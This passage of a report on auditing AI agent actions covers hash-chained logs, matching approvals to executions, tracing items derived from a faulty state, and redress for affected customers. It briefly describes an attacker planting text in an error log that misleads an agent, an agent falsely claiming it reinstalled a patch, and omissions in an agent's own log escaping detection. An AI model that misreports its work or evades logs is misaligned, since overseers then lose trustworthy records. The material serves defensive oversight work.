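Software checks the log by starting from 0000 and recalculating each hash in turn. If somebody later changes the snapshot named in entry 1, the recalculated hash will be 93d0, which doesn't match the stored a41f. If they also replace the stored hash, it won't match the previous hash recorded in entry 2, which is still a41f. Deleting entry 2 would leave a gap in the numbering and break the link to entry 3.

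Someone who controls the whole log could rewrite all three entries and produce a consistent false chain. Operators of aiAuthZ can guard against this by copying the latest hash, e2d8, to an append-only store elsewhere. A full rewrite would change the hash in the log, so it would no longer match the saved copy.

The saved hash matters even more when the retailer restores the log itself. Suppose it restores the log server from a backup made just after entry 1. The log now has one entry with a correct hash, so checking the chain would not reveal that entries 2 and 3 ever existed. But the separately saved hash, e2d8, matches nothing in the restored log, which shows that something is missing. This check can't detect the loss of entries written after the last saved hash, so the retailer should save the latest hash immediately before and after every restore.

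It also matters who stores that hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that others still have to trust an operator that runs its own append-only log. If a bank or an insurer has to rely on the gateway's record, the retailer should store the hashes with someone outside the company.

### What a valid chain cannot prove

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was true to begin with. The agent could report that it has reinstalled the patch when it hasn't, which is another reason for separate software, not the agent, to verify the repair.

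A valid chain also can't show that the log is complete, because an action that nobody recorded changes none of the hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system, excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The outside log may do less well on other cases, but the chain would still miss omissions because it covers only what was recorded.

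As a result, it is easier to prove that an agent broke the rules than that it followed them. If the retailer has a complete list of permissions, it can prove a violation with one genuine record of a restore that no permission covers. To prove that there were no violations, it would need to know that no restore is missing from the log.

The retailer can get closer to that by comparing independent records. If the backup system counted 14 restores this month and the log contains 13, someone needs to find out which restore is missing from the log. The comparison would still miss an agent that copied old files back without using the backup system.

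### Linking an approval to the action it allowed

An approval and the action it allowed usually produce separate records, often in different systems. A manager could approve deleting one customer's data, and the agent could then delete another customer's.

| | Approval record | Execution record |
|---|---|---|
| Approval number | A-60 | A-60 |
| Action | Delete customer data | Delete customer data |
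| Target | Customer 4471 | Customer 4417 |

The auditor should compare the targets in the two records, because matching the approval numbers alone would make it look as if the manager had approved this deletion. The mismatch could come from two swapped digits or from an attacker who reused the approval, and the records would look the same either way. The auditor should also count the executions, because the single-use approval may have been used twice, first for the correct deletion and then for this one.

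The comparison works only if the target in the execution record comes from the database that deleted the data. If the logging software copied the target from the approval, the two targets would always match.

For a restore, the records must also match on the snapshot, and both the snapshot and the target need fixed identifiers. At 14:10, "the production gateway" meant GW-1. Two minutes later, payments moved to the spare, which became the production gateway. An approval that identified the target only as "the production gateway" would then have appeared to allow the retailer to overwrite the server handling live payments. The enforcement point should catch such a mismatch before the action runs, and the linked records help the retailer find any it misses.

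### Tracing what came from the faulty state

Repairing the original fault may not remove everything that came from it. Suppose investigators discover a week later that the attacker had planted text in the gateway's error log and the agent had saved a note blaming the patch for slow payments. The agent then used the note to write a troubleshooting guide, add a repair rule and send a summary to a supplier's ticket system. If the retailer deletes only the note, the agent may still remove the patch because of the rule.

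The survey by Chen and colleagues calls such items descendants and measures how complete a recovery is against the descendants investigators have discovered. This example has four faulty items, including the note. If the retailer repairs three but can't inspect the supplier's ticket, it should record that it repaired three of four known items, and name the fourth. The retailer should also recreate the original situation and check whether the agent still blames the patch. If the repair involves deletion, Chen and colleagues recommend recording which storage locations the staff searched, which they couldn't reach, and any matches that remain.

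The retailer can find descendants only if each item has a record of its sources. SAFEFLOW keeps a graph of which steps depend on which. When a step fails, the system notifies the agents responsible for later steps, which can then stop, retry or make a new plan. If the spare had copied its settings from the gateway at 13:00, the retailer could see from such a graph that it should check the spare as well. The graph would not include an engineer who had pasted the agent's advice into an email.

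These recommendations are largely untested. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing descendants or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

### How an affected person can challenge the action

The gateway's record leaves three payments unexplained. A customer made one of them at 14:12, just as the retailer isolated the server. Her bank debited her account, but the shop has no order from her. She never dealt with the security agent and can't see its log.

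Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a detailed log does little for someone affected by an agent's mistake unless it is connected to a way of getting the mistake corrected. That person needs to be told that the action happened, what number identifies it, what authority the agent acted on, who will review their complaint, and what remedy they can get.

The retailer could email all three customers the number R-118, explain that a repair had interrupted their payments, and offer each the missing order or a refund. Its payments team would need to see each customer's part of the record, but not the details of the attack. Any refund would be a compensating action, with its own entry linked to R-118. If a customer instead disputed something the agent was still using, such as a fraud warning on her account, the retailer should stop the agent from relying on it during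 the review, as the survey by Chen and colleagues recommends.

Few public descriptions of agents cover this stage. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and other documents about systems that act for users. They found clear descriptions of monitoring or activity logs in 37, of recovery in two, and of a way to challenge an action in one. That last document was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent. They chose the documents for their technical detail, and one person did the main coding. The counts cover only what developers publish, so companies may have complaint procedures that these documents don't mention.

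The evidence must also still exist when someone complains. The customer might not notice the charge until her card statement arrives a month later, so a log that the retailer deleted after 14 days would not help her. But the saved disk contains thousands of other people's payment details, and Shi and DiFranzo warn against collecting or keeping more than a dispute requires. They suggest setting a retention period for each type of action and keeping the relevant records longer once a dispute begins.

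An operator can delete personal details without breaking the hash chain. aiAuthZ encrypts the details of each entry and calculates the chain from hashes of them. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted details, keeps the rest of the entry, and logs the erasure. The retailer could do the same after 90 days and still prove that it approved and carried out R-118, but it could no longer use the record to find out what had happened to a particular customer's payment.
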